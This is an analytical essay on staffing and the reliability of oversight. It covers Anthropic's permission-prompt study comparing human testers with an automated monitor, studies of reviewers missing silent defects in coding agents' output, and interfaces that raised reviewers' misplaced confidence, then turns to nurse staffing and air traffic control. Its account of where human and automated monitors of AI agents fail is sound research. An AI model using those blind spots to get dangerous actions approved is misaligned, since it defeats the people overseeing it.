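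Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

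The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

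Adding the testers' decisions to the monitor's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the monitor allowed. They caught six, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. That inference is weaker if the 116 were repeats of a few commands, and Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used.

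Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the one in long watches, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Those who got through 50 prompts may include many who had been approving everything quickly from the start. Reviewers in Turan's fatigue model also get worse as they tire, but they start out perfect, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

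Wolfe's searchers missed 30 per cent of targets when they appeared in one search in a hundred, while Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent. Neither rarity nor a long watch seems enough to explain so many misses by the testers. The searchers knew that finding the target was their job, but the prompts interrupted testers who had a coding task to finish, and many of them probably never read the command.

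The testers had little reason to be careful. They had no project of their own to lose, and any who assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm were correct. The 13.6 per cent figure may therefore underestimate how well people would guard their own systems. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was plain to anyone who read the prompt, both of which should have raised the figure. Claude Code's actual users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that rate is hard to interpret because most prompts are harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do appear to read when a decision seems worth their time.

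Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that the product would become the default. The vendor's involvement gives some protection against biased recording of the testers' decisions, but not against a choice of commands that suits the monitor. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, and a useless monitor that blocked every command would score 100 per cent. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between 143 and 937. Anthropic's other tests of the monitor do not compare people and software on the same commands.

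### Reviewers who check and still miss

Inattention cannot explain every miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who could already program in Python and had every opportunity to look closely. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent wrote two correctly. Two others contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The remaining two contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

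Participants usually dealt with the visible failures. They missed 43 (61 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results and fixed the other 28. In 34 of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

These participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, for instance by running the code on an example or asking the agent to look again, but their checks often could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and refunds but ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35 cases. In five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant, and in another four they recognised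 the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra time came after the discovery, because a person who finds a defect still has to repair it. The difference therefore doesn't show that a staffing cut that halved the time per review would make reviewers miss defects they would otherwise catch. The researchers would have had to impose deadlines to measure the effect of time itself.

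The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17 per cent among beginners to 39 per cent among intermediate programmers and 57 per cent among advanced programmers. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they support the concern that a staff cut does extra harm when it removes expertise. The remaining reviewers might give little warning of that harm, since the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

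Feedback also helped people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them their results, and the share of these defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They chose additional checks better and interpreted them better, but did not run them more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, it is a problem for anyone overseeing a reliable agent, because most of that agent's failures will follow a long run of successes.

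The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 per cent of those in the charges task and 8 per cent in another task, so the overall miss rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were also short, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Faster review without fewer misses

If reviewers struggle to find the right evidence, better software might find it for them and let a smaller team keep up. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

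In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once using the existing log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the right figure.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The list took the most time, nearly nine minutes per task on average, compared with about six and a half for each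 of the other formats. Each format had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list and linked each item to the relevant place in the log. Participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of each set were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Across all answers, the time fell only from 233 seconds to 221. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but with 12 participants this difference could easily be due to chance.

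The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, as people rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface also saved time, but people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, a miss rate of 46 per cent.

The new interface also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements caused this. A tick appeared whenever the agent logged a requirement as met, whether or not it was.

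On these figures, the saving in review time over all answers is about 5 per cent, equivalent to one reviewer in 20. A manager who saw only the review times might conclude that the team could be smaller, but the remaining reviewers would let through as many wrong answers as before, with greater confidence. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and several said they would not go to that trouble in ordinary work.

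### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

The findings so far concern a single session, but Mitchell and colleagues claim that over months and years "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the reviewer loses practice, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns about. The reviewer also intervenes less often, loses track of the situation, and begins to approve whatever looks plausible. Much of this argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they are needed.

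Mitchell and colleagues add a step specific to AI. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, giving the next reviewer even less reason to look further.

The 2026 experiments support parts of this argument. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the advanced programmers caught the most silent defects, as one would expect if oversight depends on skill in the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools alone will not solve the problem, partly because explanations can increase misplaced trust, and Grunde-McLaughlin's third study fits that view well.

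The central claim, that overseeing causes the skill to decline, remains untested. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, which is too short a time to forget how to read a command, so boredom or habit is a likelier explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and the defects they fixed. Heavy users might have done worse if long use of agents wears skills down, but a comparison among 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and keen programmers may also use agents the most. The same participants got better at oversight between the first round and the second, so practice with quick feedback seems able to build the skill, at least over an hour or two.

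One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that generating all her code with AI was making her coding skills rusty. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar accounts from developers, along with early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how many agent errors a person catches. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months, have some of them regularly do the work without an agent, and give both groups the same planted errors at intervals.

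The opposing view is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is a persuasive argument that agents are harder to judge, but it does not show that people get worse at judging them over time, which is the point in dispute.

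If they are right, the harm from thin staffing would build up slowly. Several of their remedies, such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, take reviewers away from the queue. For the team of six in the queueing example, a ten-minute break for each reviewer every hour would use up all the spare capacity. A seventh reviewer would make the breaks feasible. A company that has cut its team to the minimum therefore lacks the reviewer time for measures that might keep the team competent.

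### What a second reviewer would add

Every result from the three agent studies describes one person working alone. None of the researchers varied the number of reviewers, so estimating the effect of a staffing cut requires assumptions about how several people's catches combine.

Two reviewers who each catch 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch 1 − 0.864², or 25 per cent, if both check every command and their mistakes are unrelated. Removing one of them would raise the miss rate from 75 to 86 per cent. Matching the monitor would take 16 such reviewers on every command. Real pairs would probably catch less than the formula predicts, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases and each may leave the careful reading to the other. Wolfe's pairs, who searched together, did not overcome the rarity effect. Separate readings may work better. *Comparing Breast Screening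 Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image.

More often, a team divides the work, and a cut gives each person more of it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that reviewers catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands among their first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that. Eight people sharing 400 prompts would review 50 each and catch 17 per cent. Four people would review 100 each and catch 11 per cent. That loss of six percentage points matters, but it is small compared with the gap between either team and the monitor, because reviewers this inattentive have few catches to lose. A team that began by catching 90 per cent could lose far more from the same cut.

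Real teams also reorganise. Porat and colleagues compared single operators with teams controlling the same number of vehicles, and the teams generally performed better. Single operators did better when the tasks were similar or the areas they watched overlapped, because teams then had to put effort into coordinating. The same might be true of reviewers overseeing near-identical agents, so a modest cut could do less harm than the drop in headcount implies, but no one has tested this with agents.

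An even larger gap is that none of the three studies measured how long a reviewer takes to notice that a running agent is doing damage. Anthropic's testers made their decisions at an approval gate, while Dissanayake's participants, and most of Grunde-McLaughlin's, judged finished work. The best figures for live monitoring therefore still come from drone pilots with audible alerts.

An experiment on team size would need about as many planted commands as the 1,053 Anthropic used. Researchers would need about 520 for each of two team sizes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 17 and 11 per cent, or somewhat more if teammates influence one another.

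## Hospital records on nurse staffing, late checks and deaths

Ordinary changes in hospital staffing provide something like the missing experiment on team size. The number of nurses on a ward changes with staff sickness, vacancies and the flow of patients, and electronic records show when nurses checked each patient and who died. These changes aren't random, so a link between short staffing and deaths may have another cause. But the emergencies are real, and some of the studies cover hundreds of thousands of patients.

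### Missed checks on the sickest patients

Nurses on ordinary wards check each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs at intervals rather than continuously. Many English hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which gives up to three points for each of six vital signs, depending on how far it is from normal, and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. The higher the score, the sooner the next check is due. A late check adds to detection latency, because a patient who gets worse just after one check may go unnoticed until the next.

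Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, studied three years of records from 32 general wards of one English hospital, covering 538,238 nursing shifts and 2.86 million sets of vital signs. They counted a check as missed once it was overdue by more than two-thirds of the planned interval, so the missed checks include many that were done very late. For example, a check due after an hour counted as missed after 100 minutes.

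Nurses missed 16 per cent of all checks, but 44 per cent of those on the sickest patients, whose scores were 6 or higher. The difference may reflect how a missed check is defined rather than neglect, because the definition allows only 40 minutes' grace for an hourly check but eight hours for a check due every 12 hours.

Registered nurses, who have university-level training, provided an average of 4.75 hours of care per patient per day, or roughly one nurse for every five patients. Griffiths and colleagues found that, for the sickest patients, the rate of missed checks was 2% lower for each extra hour of this care (an incidence rate ratio of 0.98). If nurses miss 44 of every 100 checks, one more hour per patient per day would reduce that to about 43. On a ward of 30 patients, the hospital would have to pay for 30 more nurse hours a day.

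By the same ratio, halving the registered nurses would raise the figure only from 44 to about 46. That estimate is unreliable because staffing on a given ward typically varied by about 18 per cent around its average, so the records contain few days that resemble a halved team. Small daily variations may be a poor guide to the effect of a large cut, since each nurse removed could do more harm than the last, as in the queueing example.

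Griffiths and colleagues found some sign that, across all patients, extra staff made the most difference on wards with few staff and stopped helping at about ten hours of total care per patient per day. For the sickest patients, they found no such levelling off as registered-nurse hours increased.

*The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, a systematic review, found that almost all studies linked low staffing to more missed care. But every one of them relied on subjective measures, mostly nurses' recollections, and a nurse who feels overworked may remember more omissions. Computer-timed records, which don't depend on memory, also show the link, but it is small.

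### Responses to abnormal readings and alarms

A check helps only if someone acts on the result. In *The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*, Smith, Redfern and colleagues used records from the same 32 wards to study whether staff did so. The hospital's rules required hourly checks and a doctor within 30 minutes for a score of 7 or more. The electronic records did not include doctors' visits, so the researchers counted a failure to respond unless the records showed, within four hours, a fall in the score to below 7, a move to intensive care, or a decision to begin end-of-life care.

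Half of the 114,504 readings at this level had no recorded resolution in time. An extra registered-nurse hour multiplied that share by 0.98, which would lower it from 50 per cent to 49. Smith and colleagues allowed 16 hours for readings of 6 or more. Of these, 84 per cent resolved, and staffing made no detectable difference.

"Failure to respond" is a harsh name for this outcome, because a nurse may have given a drug at once without leaving a trace in the records used, and a patient can stay very ill despite prompt treatment. The measure's time limit is also too long to show many of the delays that matter in an emergency. A patient who recovered in the third hour would count as a success whether the team responded in 20 minutes or two hours. Smith and colleagues recommend repeating the study with shorter time limits.

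Video gives much more precise timings than hospital records. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a team led by Christopher Bonafide filmed 38 nurses looking after 100 children and timed their responses to bedside alarms. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses took about a minute to answer an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, but just over ten minutes for other alarms. According to HealthDay, nurses with one patient responded faster than those with several, and responses slowed a little with every hour of the shift.

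The comparison between nurses with one patient and nurses with several is the closest thing here to a direct measurement of how load affects response latency. It is confounded by how ill the patients were, because a hospital will probably assign a nurse to only one child when that child is very ill, and any nurse would respond faster to that child's alarms. The slowing over the shift resembles the decline in performance that psychologists find when people monitor something for a long time.

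A slow average response can also be sensible. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, called for any action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. A nurse who ran to all of them would have little time for anything else. HealthDay also reports that nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Response times alone can't show whether experienced nurses have learned which alarms they can safely leave or have become complacent.

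*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports that nurses were similarly selective in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. Cameras captured 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26 per cent of the alarms, and those responses took a median of 55 seconds. Many of the other alarms probably stopped before anyone could have arrived, since the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds. Nurses said they looked at a handheld device and considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go. They were also more likely to go if the alarm continued.

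The unit normally had one nurse for every two infants, and Joshi and colleagues did not compare better-staffed shifts with worse-staffed ones. Their results show that even in a well-staffed unit, nurses leave most alarms without an immediate visit, so the number of unanswered alarms would be a poor measure of whether a unit has enough nurses.

### Deaths after understaffed days

Researchers who study staffing and deaths usually report a hazard, the chance of dying at a given moment for a patient who is still alive. On the same 32 English wards, Griffiths and colleagues found that each day of registered-nurse staffing below the ward's own average during the first five days of a stay was associated with a 3 per cent higher hazard of death. When they instead counted days with fewer nurses than the hospital had planned, the increase was 9 per cent.

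Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, studied far more patients, with 626,313 in 185 units run by four English hospital trusts. They also compared each ward with its own average, and found an 8 per cent higher hazard of death for each understaffed day among a patient's first five. The effects multiply in their model, so a patient whose ward was understaffed on all five days would have a hazard about 46 per cent higher than one whose ward was never understaffed.

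If those associations are entirely causal, raising nurse and support staffing to the wards' normal levels would have prevented 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths, about one in five. That is a large reduction to expect from correcting an average shortfall of about 17 per cent.

A study from Japan found a smaller difference. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) examined 77,289 admissions to 82 wards. They paired patients who had received less nursing than their ward's annual median with patients who had received more, matching them on age, diagnosis, severity of illness and other characteristics. Among the 28,846 pairs, the understaffed group had received about 4.1 hours of nursing a day and the other group 4.5. In the understaffed group, 3.1 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 2.8 per cent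 in the other group, a difference of 98 deaths.

Short staffing in the evening and at night made no significant difference to deaths (3.1 against 3.0 per cent). This is weak evidence that a hospital can safely cut nurses at night, because staffing also varied less then. Before matching, the understaffed group had 19 per cent less nursing than the other group during the day, but only 10 per cent less in the evening and at night, so any effect on deaths would probably have been smaller. Morioka and colleagues also report that when they moved the cut-off between the two groups, deaths were higher in the understaffed group at all times of day.

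These studies compare ordinary days with slightly worse ones, and they do not show a point at which care breaks down. Griffiths and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between registered-nurse hours and the hazard of death. They contrast this with a study of 83 German hospitals, in which deaths rose only once more than 92.5 per cent of beds were full. Bed occupancy is similar to the utilisation of a review team, and the German pattern is to be expected if spare capacity absorbs small shocks until it runs out. The English wards were close to or above that level for much of the study, so they may have had no spare capacity.

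### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both staffing and deaths, creating or hiding a link between them. It can make the benefit of nurses look smaller or larger than it is. If managers send extra nurses to wards with very sick patients, good staffing will coincide with high risk, and the records will understate the benefit. But nursing hours per patient fall when a ward fills up. A full ward also keeps its doctors, pharmacists and porters busier, and some of the harm from their heavier workload could look like an effect of too few nurses.

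Comparing each ward with its own average removes permanent differences between wards, such as a cancer ward having both more nurses and more deaths than a surgical one. Researchers also adjust for each patient's age and illnesses. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether weekends, when hospitals have fewer staff of every kind, could explain their result. The effect of low nurse staffing hardly changed. Saville and colleagues found the same for weekends and the time of year.

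Griffiths and colleagues found no increase in deaths when they counted only the days on which registered-nurse hours fell below 80 per cent of the ward's average, although those days should be the most dangerous if short staffing kills patients. They suspect that managers borrowed nurses from other wards on such days, which the rosters did not record. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the data are least reliable for the kind of shortage that a large staffing cut would produce.

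The findings on length of stay raise another doubt. Saville and colleagues found that stays were 69 per cent longer when every one of the first five days was understaffed. In the matched Japanese groups, the difference was about 6 per cent. Losing an hour or so of nursing a day seems unlikely to lengthen a stay by two-thirds. Perhaps wards full of slow-recovering patients have both long stays and fewer nurse hours per patient. If something like that affects the estimate for length of stay, it could also affect the one for deaths.

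Results also conflict between shifts. Morioka and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked short staffing to more deaths in the evening and fewer in the morning, but found no difference at night. Short staffing is unlikely to have protected the morning patients, so some unmeasured difference between the days or the patients probably produced that result.

### Strikes and parental leave

A better test would use a staff shortage unrelated to how ill the patients were. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner used nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004. Gruber told the television station KARE 11 that they compared patients in hospital during a strike with those before and after it. In *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012), they found that deaths in hospital were 18.3 per cent higher among patients admitted during a strike, and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7 per cent higher. If 20 of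 every 1,000 patients would normally die, the increase in deaths is nearly four per 1,000.

The patients admitted during strikes were about as ill as usual and received about as much treatment, so differences between patients are less likely to have confounded the results. However, a strike is a severe and unusual shortage. Many experienced nurses leave on the same day, and the people covering for them may be working on unfamiliar wards during a bitter dispute. The results are therefore good evidence that a sudden loss of nurses increases deaths, but a poor basis for estimating how many deaths a planned 10 per cent cut would cause.

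In Denmark, a nursing shortage developed more slowly. In 1994 the government began to offer parents up to a year's leave for each child aged eight or under. Nearly all nurses were women, many took the leave, and employers could not find enough replacements. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, estimate that the programme reduced the number of nurses by 15 per cent in hospitals and 10 per cent in nursing homes. They compared places that lost many nurses with places that lost fewer. The size of the loss depended largely on how many of the staff had young children.

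More heart attack patients returned to hospital within 30 days, but the researchers found no evidence that hospital deaths increased. The ward records suggest that deaths should have risen, because the staffing loss was about as large as the average shortfall in the study by Saville and colleagues and lasted for years. There could still be an effect too small to detect, but one as large as the English estimates should have been visible.

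Danish hospitals had time to adapt. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Friedrich and Hackmann describe how they delayed introducing new technology, sent some non-urgent patients to less affected hospitals, and coordinated leave to keep too many nurses from being away at once. A ward that is unexpectedly two nurses short can do little of this. That difference may explain why a shortage lasting years did less measurable harm in Danish hospitals than a strike did in New York. It also suggests that a company that plans a cut in reviewers, and pauses some of its AI agents first, may fare better than one that loses the same number of people without warning.

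Outcomes were much worse in nursing homes, where the draft reports a 13 per cent increase in deaths among residents aged 85 and over in the first three years. Hospitals had about three nurses for every doctor, while nursing homes had about 300, so in a nursing home a nurse was often the only trained person who could notice that a resident was getting worse and recommend a transfer to hospital. After nursing homes lost nurses, the sickest residents became less likely to go to hospital, and more residents died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital might have treated.

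In AI agent terms, the remaining nurses were escalating fewer of the cases that most needed it. Many people who review AI agents, like the nursing home's staff, have nobody after them to catch what they miss. The comparison suggests that the same cut does more harm when the person removed was the last check.

Legal minimum staffing levels make it possible to study the effect of adding nurses rather than cutting them. Saville and colleagues found that extra nurses can save money overall by shortening hospital stays, which they report is consistent with Matthew McHugh's modelling of higher registered-nurse staffing in Australia.

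### Why delays barely change when deaths do

On the 32 English wards, an extra hour of registered nursing per patient was associated with about 2 per cent fewer missed checks on the sickest patients and a 3 per cent lower hazard of death. Although these figures are similar, the reduction in missed checks could explain the lower hazard only if each check had a very large effect on a patient's risk of death.

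Griffiths and colleagues found that the hazard of death was 34 per cent higher for each day on which nurses missed an above-average share of a very sick patient's checks. As a rough calculation, suppose that an extra nurse hour prevented this on one patient day in every hundred. The average hazard would then fall by about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the reduction that the researchers found.

Griffiths and colleagues also tested the connection by adding missed checks to the statistical model to see whether the effect of staffing disappeared. When they counted days of below-average staffing, the increase in hazard fell from 3 per cent to a statistically insignificant 1 per cent. When they counted hours of nursing instead, adding missed checks made no difference to the effect of staffing. They call the evidence ambiguous and think there are probably several mechanisms.

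Nurses may use their judgment to protect the checks that matter most. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, nurses told interviewers that they put emergency patients' alarms first when short-staffed. If they choose well, a short-staffed ward will have more late checks, but mostly on patients who can wait. The average delay would then be a poor measure of danger. Harm would come from the occasional wrong choice, as when a dangerous action is labeled routine in a priority queue.

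Nurses' judgment about which checks are safe to skip can't fully explain the missed checks, because patients with many missed checks were more likely to die. If nurses had skipped only the safe checks, those patients would have been less likely to die. But part of this link may exist because nurses deliberately check dying patients less often to avoid disturbing them.

A second explanation is that the records show whether a nurse did a task, but staffing affects how well the nurse does it. A hurried nurse can record a pulse on time and not notice that the patient has become confused, or can call a doctor and leave out the most important fact. The Danish nursing homes fit this explanation, since the change there was in which residents went to hospital. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also fit it, since they ran extra checks and still missed most silent defects.

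Short staffing may also harm patients because staff miss work other than monitoring. The review of missed care found that nurses reported leaving out planning and communication more often than clinical tasks. On the English wards, an extra hour from nursing assistants reduced the odds of a missed nutrition assessment by 20 per cent, a far stronger effect than any found for vital signs. If patients die because nobody helped them to eat or gave them medicine on time, part of the effect of nurse staffing has no equivalent in agent oversight, where watching and intervening are most of the job. Hospital death rates would then overstate the risk a company takes when it cuts reviewers.

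Finally, confounding may have inflated the effect on deaths, while crude timing hid part of the effect on delays. A four-hour window cannot show a 40-minute delay, and checks skipped because the patient is away having a scan add noise. If both happened, the mismatch between the two effects would be smaller than it looks. Given the strike study, the effect on deaths is unlikely to be entirely spurious, but the evidence from the Danish hospitals casts doubt on the largest estimates.

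Griffiths and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot use the rate of missed checks to decide how many nurses they need. A company that cuts its reviewers should be similarly cautious about using average response time to judge whether it has kept enough of them. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be a more direct test.

### Assistants and agency staff

A hospital that is short of registered nurses can give some of the work to assistants, who need less training and cost less. On the 32 English wards, registered nurses and assistants had different strengths.

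| Outcome | One more registered-nurse hour per patient per day | One more assistant hour per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Missed checks, all patients | 2% fewer | 5% fewer |
| Missed checks, sickest patients | 2% fewer | No change |
| No resolution within four hours (score of 7 or more) | 2% fewer | 1% fewer, possibly chance |
| Missed nutrition assessments | 3% lower odds, possibly chance | 20% lower odds |
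| Hazard of death | 3% lower | 1% higher, possibly chance |

Across all patients, an hour of an assistant's work prevented more missed checks than an hour of a registered nurse's. A manager who judged the ward by its overall rate of checks could therefore replace nurses with assistants and improve that rate, while checks on the sickest patients became slightly less reliable. On wards for older people, however, more assistants did mean fewer missed checks on very sick patients.

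Smith and colleagues conclude that assistants did not substitute for registered nurses in responding to the most abnormal readings, and suggest that assistants lack the training to interpret such readings. The explanation is reasonable, but the figures support it only weakly. The estimated ratios were 0.98 for nurses and 0.99 for assistants, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely, so the study can't show that the two groups differed. The difference is clearer for missed checks on the sickest patients.

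Too many assistants may also cause problems. Griffiths and colleagues found that deaths appeared to increase when assistant hours were either well below or well above the ward's usual level, though this result was not firm. They suggest that registered nurses with many assistants have to delegate more and spend more time supervising. In the larger study, Saville and colleagues found that a day short of support staff was nearly as dangerous as a day short of nurses (7 against 8 per cent). But among patients who were very ill on arrival, a shortage of support staff was associated with fewer deaths, which is unlikely to be a causal effect.

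Danish employers replaced assistants who took parental leave but did not hire extra assistants to cover for the missing nurses. Friedrich and Hackmann take this as a sign that assistants could not do the nurses' work. The law also restricted what assistants could do, so the Danish case does not show how well they would have done that work if allowed.

A hospital can also fill gaps with qualified nurses from an outside agency. Saville and colleagues draw on an earlier analysis of the same data, which found that agency staff saved lives compared with leaving a shift short, but 62 per cent fewer than permanent staff would have. Filling every gap with permanent staff would have prevented an estimated 6,527 deaths, while using agency staff would have prevented 2,477. Even at the same pay, agency staff would cost £7,320 for each year of healthy life gained, against £2,778 for permanent staff.

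The amount of temporary help seems to matter. On the 32 wards, days with at least 1.5 hours of temporary registered nursing per patient were associated with a 12 per cent higher hazard of death, while smaller amounts made no significant difference. A few newcomers can ask their colleagues where things are and which patients are causing concern, but this gets harder when much of the team is new. The strikes are weaker evidence for this. The Stranger's *Do Nurse Strikes Have Killer Consequences* (2010) reports, from an early draft of Gruber and Kleiner's study, that patients did just as badly in hospitals that hired replacement workers.

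Confounding may again explain part of the gap between agency and permanent staff, since hospitals probably call agencies on their worst days. But qualified outsiders may also catch less because they don't know the patient. Someone who has nursed a patient for three days can tell that he is quieter than yesterday, which no chart shows. A contractor who replaces an AI agent's reviewers after a staffing cut would lack the same kind of familiarity with the agent. None of these staffing studies compared nurses with software, although hospitals already use automated deterioration alerts and AI-supported mammography.

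## Staffing statistics and accident investigations in air traffic control

Air traffic control facilities can adjust to a staff shortage more easily than hospital wards can, by making some aircraft wait. A shortage may cause delays long before it causes accidents, so a good safety record does not show that a facility has enough staff.

### Positions, spacing and delay

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart by giving pilots instructions over the radio. A busy tower divides this work into positions. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the positions at Reagan National Airport near Washington in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026). A local controller handles landings and takeoffs, a helicopter controller handles helicopters crossing the area, and a ground controller handles aircraft on the taxiways. An assistant watches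 for conflicts that the local controller may miss, and a supervisor decides which positions to open.

Combining positions means one controller does the work of two. Supervisors often do this in quiet periods, and some controllers like it. One at Reagan told investigators that it helped him build a better picture of the traffic and saved him from coordinating with a colleague. Porat and colleagues found a similar advantage for single drone operators whose tasks overlapped. But combining positions raises the load per controller, just as dismissing someone would, even when plenty of controllers are in the building.

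When there is too much traffic, a facility can open another position or reduce the flow. It can ask neighbouring facilities to leave wider gaps between arriving aircraft, tell pilots to slow down or circle, or keep departures on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, can also lower an airport's arrival rate, the number of aircraft it can accept in an hour.

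### How many controllers the FAA needs

Congress asked for an independent study of the controller shortage, and a committee of experts published *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, June 2025). It compared two ways of calculating how many controllers each facility needs. The FAA's traditional model estimates how much time controllers spend on each aircraft, and sets targets high enough to fill every necessary position on a day busier than 90% of days. The FAA developed the alternative with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). This model starts with a survey of facility managers and gives much higher targets.

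Under the traditional model, 31 per cent of the 313 facilities were more than 10 per cent below their staffing targets in 2024, and about 30 per cent were more than 10 per cent above them. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only two-thirds of the controllers its model called for, partly because of government shutdowns and the pandemic. The committee estimates that, unless hiring and training improve, a recruit will need an average of at least 4.8 years to get from job offer to full certification at the centres that handle aircraft between airports.

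NATCA rejected the report on the day it came out. In *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (NATCA, 2025), the union calls the traditional staffing model the root cause of the crisis. It puts the national shortage at about 3,800 controllers and says more than 41 per cent of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week.

The committee mainly replies that the FAA never followed the model closely enough to test it. If an agency hires two-thirds of the people its model calls for, the shortage is poor evidence against the model. The committee also thinks the alternative probably overestimates the time controllers need for duties such as training, and it values the traditional model because it can forecast staffing for future traffic.

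This is a good answer to the claim that the model caused the shortage, but it doesn't show that the targets are high enough. The committee concedes that the FAA's estimates of the time each aircraft takes are at least a decade old, and that the model may allow too little time for other duties. It could not determine from the available data whether either model was accurate.

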